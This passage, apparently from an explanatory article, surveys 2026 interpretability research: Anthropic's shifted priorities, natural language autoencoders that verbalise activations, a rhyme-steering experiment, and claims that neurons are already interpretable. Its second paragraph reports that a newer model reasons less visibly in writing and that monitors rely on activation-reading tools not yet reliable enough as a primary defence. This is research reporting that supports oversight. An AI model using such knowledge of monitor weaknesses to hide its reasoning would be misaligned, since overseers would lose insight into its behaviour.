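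Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, described a similar change a year later. According to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), the company's interpretability team had historically tried to understand networks fully by breaking them into interpretable components. The team now prioritizes work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, while translating activations into text is proving easier.

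The need has also become more urgent. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so people can learn less from what it writes. Anthropic's monitors now build on tools that translate activations, although the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be a primary defence.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes one such tool. One copy of a language model turns a list of activations into a short text, and a second copy tries to reconstruct the activations from the text alone. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstructions, and the texts eventually preserve 60% to 80% of the variation in the activations.

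Fraser-Taliente and colleagues contrast this with sparse autoencoders, which can only describe activations as a weighted sum of features from a fixed dictionary. Text can describe how things are related, and nobody has to label thousands of features first. But text has no coefficients, so a reader can't tell from it alone how much any part of it affects the model's answer.

To find that out, the researchers edit the text and convert it back into activations. In one test, Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a rhyme, and the text suggested the model planned to end with "rabbit". The researchers changed the text to refer to a mouse and added the resulting difference in activations to the model's own. This changed the rhyme about half the time.

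The texts also contain invented details, although their general theme is usually right. For a passage about a historical dynasty, a text might name a king the passage doesn't mention. The researchers trust claims more when they recur across neighbouring words.

Researchers at another company, Goodfire, argue almost the opposite, that ordinary units are readable. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata revisited InceptionV1, the network with the unit for cats and cars. Cammarata helped describe that unit in 2020, but now blames most of the apparent mixing on flaws in the network's design rather than on superposition. In a version with common design improvements but the same size and training data, 99% to 100% of the units in the last layer were easy to interpret, compared with almost none in the original.

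In November, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) added evidence from language models in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. They found that the models' units could be described concisely and predicted. Cammarata presents the broader claim as a working hypothesis. If it holds for other image networks, the coefficients in their last layers would already apply to features that people can name, without a list of attributes or a learned dictionary.
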